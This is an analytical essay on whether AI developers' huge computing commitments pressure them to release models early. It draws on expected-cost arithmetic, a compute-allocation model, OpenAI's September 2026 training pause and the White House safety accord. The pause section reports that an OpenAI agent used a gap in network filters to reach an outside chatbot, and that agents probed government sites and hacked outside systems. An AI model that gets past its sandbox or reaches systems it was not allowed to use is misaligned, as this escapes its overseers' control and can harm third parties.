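The best argument that capital spending affects safety is that it puts developers under financial pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. She argues that developers have to outpace their competitors to earn a profit on this money.

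A bill that a company must pay whether or not it releases a model doesn't by itself change the cost of waiting. Suppose a new model would bring in $2 billion a month, and releasing it a month early, before the tests are finished, adds a 5% chance of an accident that costs $60 billion. The expected cost is $3 billion, more than the $2 billion gained, so the company should wait whether it owes its suppliers $1 billion a month or $5 billion.

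Debt matters when the company could go bankrupt. If its owners have only $20 billion to lose, and creditors and victims would bear the rest, the owners' expected loss is $1 billion and they gain from releasing early. Owners also gain from releasing early if the company can't pay its next bill without the new revenue. The pressure to release early should therefore be strongest on developers with small reserves. Anthropic isn't yet one of them, since its cash and investments cover its computing obligations for more than a year.

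Commitments may also affect how a developer divides its computing. A company that needs revenue may move chips from research to customers, which would slow its progress but also take chips from safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that moving computing from customers to safety research early on could lower a 75% probability of catastrophe to 51%, or a 25% probability to 14%. A developer with large monthly bills would find it hard to give up the revenue from those customers.

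Direct evidence that a company released a model early for financial reasons would be a document such as an internal memo tying the release date to a payment or a share sale. Mills doesn't name a model released early for those reasons. The closest case is in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), which summarizes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI took too little care, but Basu doesn't connect this with the company's debts or its need for funding.

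OpenAI's delayed share offering is evidence both for and against Mills's view. On September 12, 2026, Altman ruled out going public that year because of the safety work the company had to do (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*; Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Basu reports that he later said OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Altman seems to accept that public shareholders would make such decisions harder, which supports Mills. But he was also willing to put off a large source of money, which counts against Mills. The delay may have cost OpenAI little, though, because it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

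Anthropic went public in November with some protection against shareholder pressure. The law requires it to balance shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose, and a company its founders control holds 50.1% of the general vote, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Neither arrangement reduces the minimum payments it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

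On September 20, an OpenAI agent training on search tasks with a stored copy of the web used a gap in the company's network filters to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on October 1. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls it the company's second in three months.

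So a company with some of the largest computing commitments in the world was able to stop its most important research. But its losses from the pause were limited. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services for other software developers kept running, so OpenAI lost research time but little or no revenue. The delay was also short, at eleven days. In Gan's model, arriving eleven days after two rivals lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to 32.7%. For a $1 trillion prize, that is an expected loss of $6 billion, which even a company in a hard race might accept to avoid a serious security failure. The pause shows that OpenAI will accept some delay for the sake of security, but it could still be racing.

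A year-long pause would be a much better test. So would delaying a finished product that customers were waiting to buy, because the company would give up revenue it needs to pay for its computing.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, during OpenAI's pause: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of oversight, which Gan describes:

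- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board.

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", according to Basu. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that on the same day President Trump repeated his support for building data centers quickly.

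Gan concludes from his model that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits might lead developers to put more into safety. If every developer had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Part of the benefit disappears because developers respond by racing harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75% and leaving less for customers. Gan doesn't model how well the audits themselves would work, so they could do more good than this by catching dangerous models before release.

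A developer that slowed down alone would achieve little in the model. If only one of the three adopted the common rule's research share, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

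### Spending plans after the pause and the accord

Neither event seems to have changed the largest companies' spending plans. By Fitzgerald's count, the top of their combined range for 2026 fell by only $5 billion between July and late October, because of Microsoft's late deliveries. Google and Meta, which had signed the accord, planned to spend at least as much as before. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the four largest spenders, hadn't signed it.

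The developers kept going too. OpenAI presented a new set of products on the day of the accord, while its training was still paused. It did not talk about lower capacity in 2027 until after the November elections. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus, filed four weeks after the accord, described plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing.

Unsurprisingly, the plans didn't change. An eleven-day pause is no reason to cancel a data center that opens in 2028, and the accord didn't call for lower spending. A binding limit on speed might change the plans. Fitzgerald forecasts a trillion dollars for 2027 "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market", so he evidently thinks a slowdown would reduce spending. In Gan's model, spending would not fall, because developers would shift the spare computing to customers. That seems plausible while capacity is short, but customers might want less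 computing if the models stopped improving.

Taking more care over safety can raise a developer's spending. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports the overhead from the monitoring that OpenAI introduced around its first pause. If that overhead applied to all of a developer's work, the developer would need $12 billion of computing to do what $10 billion did before.
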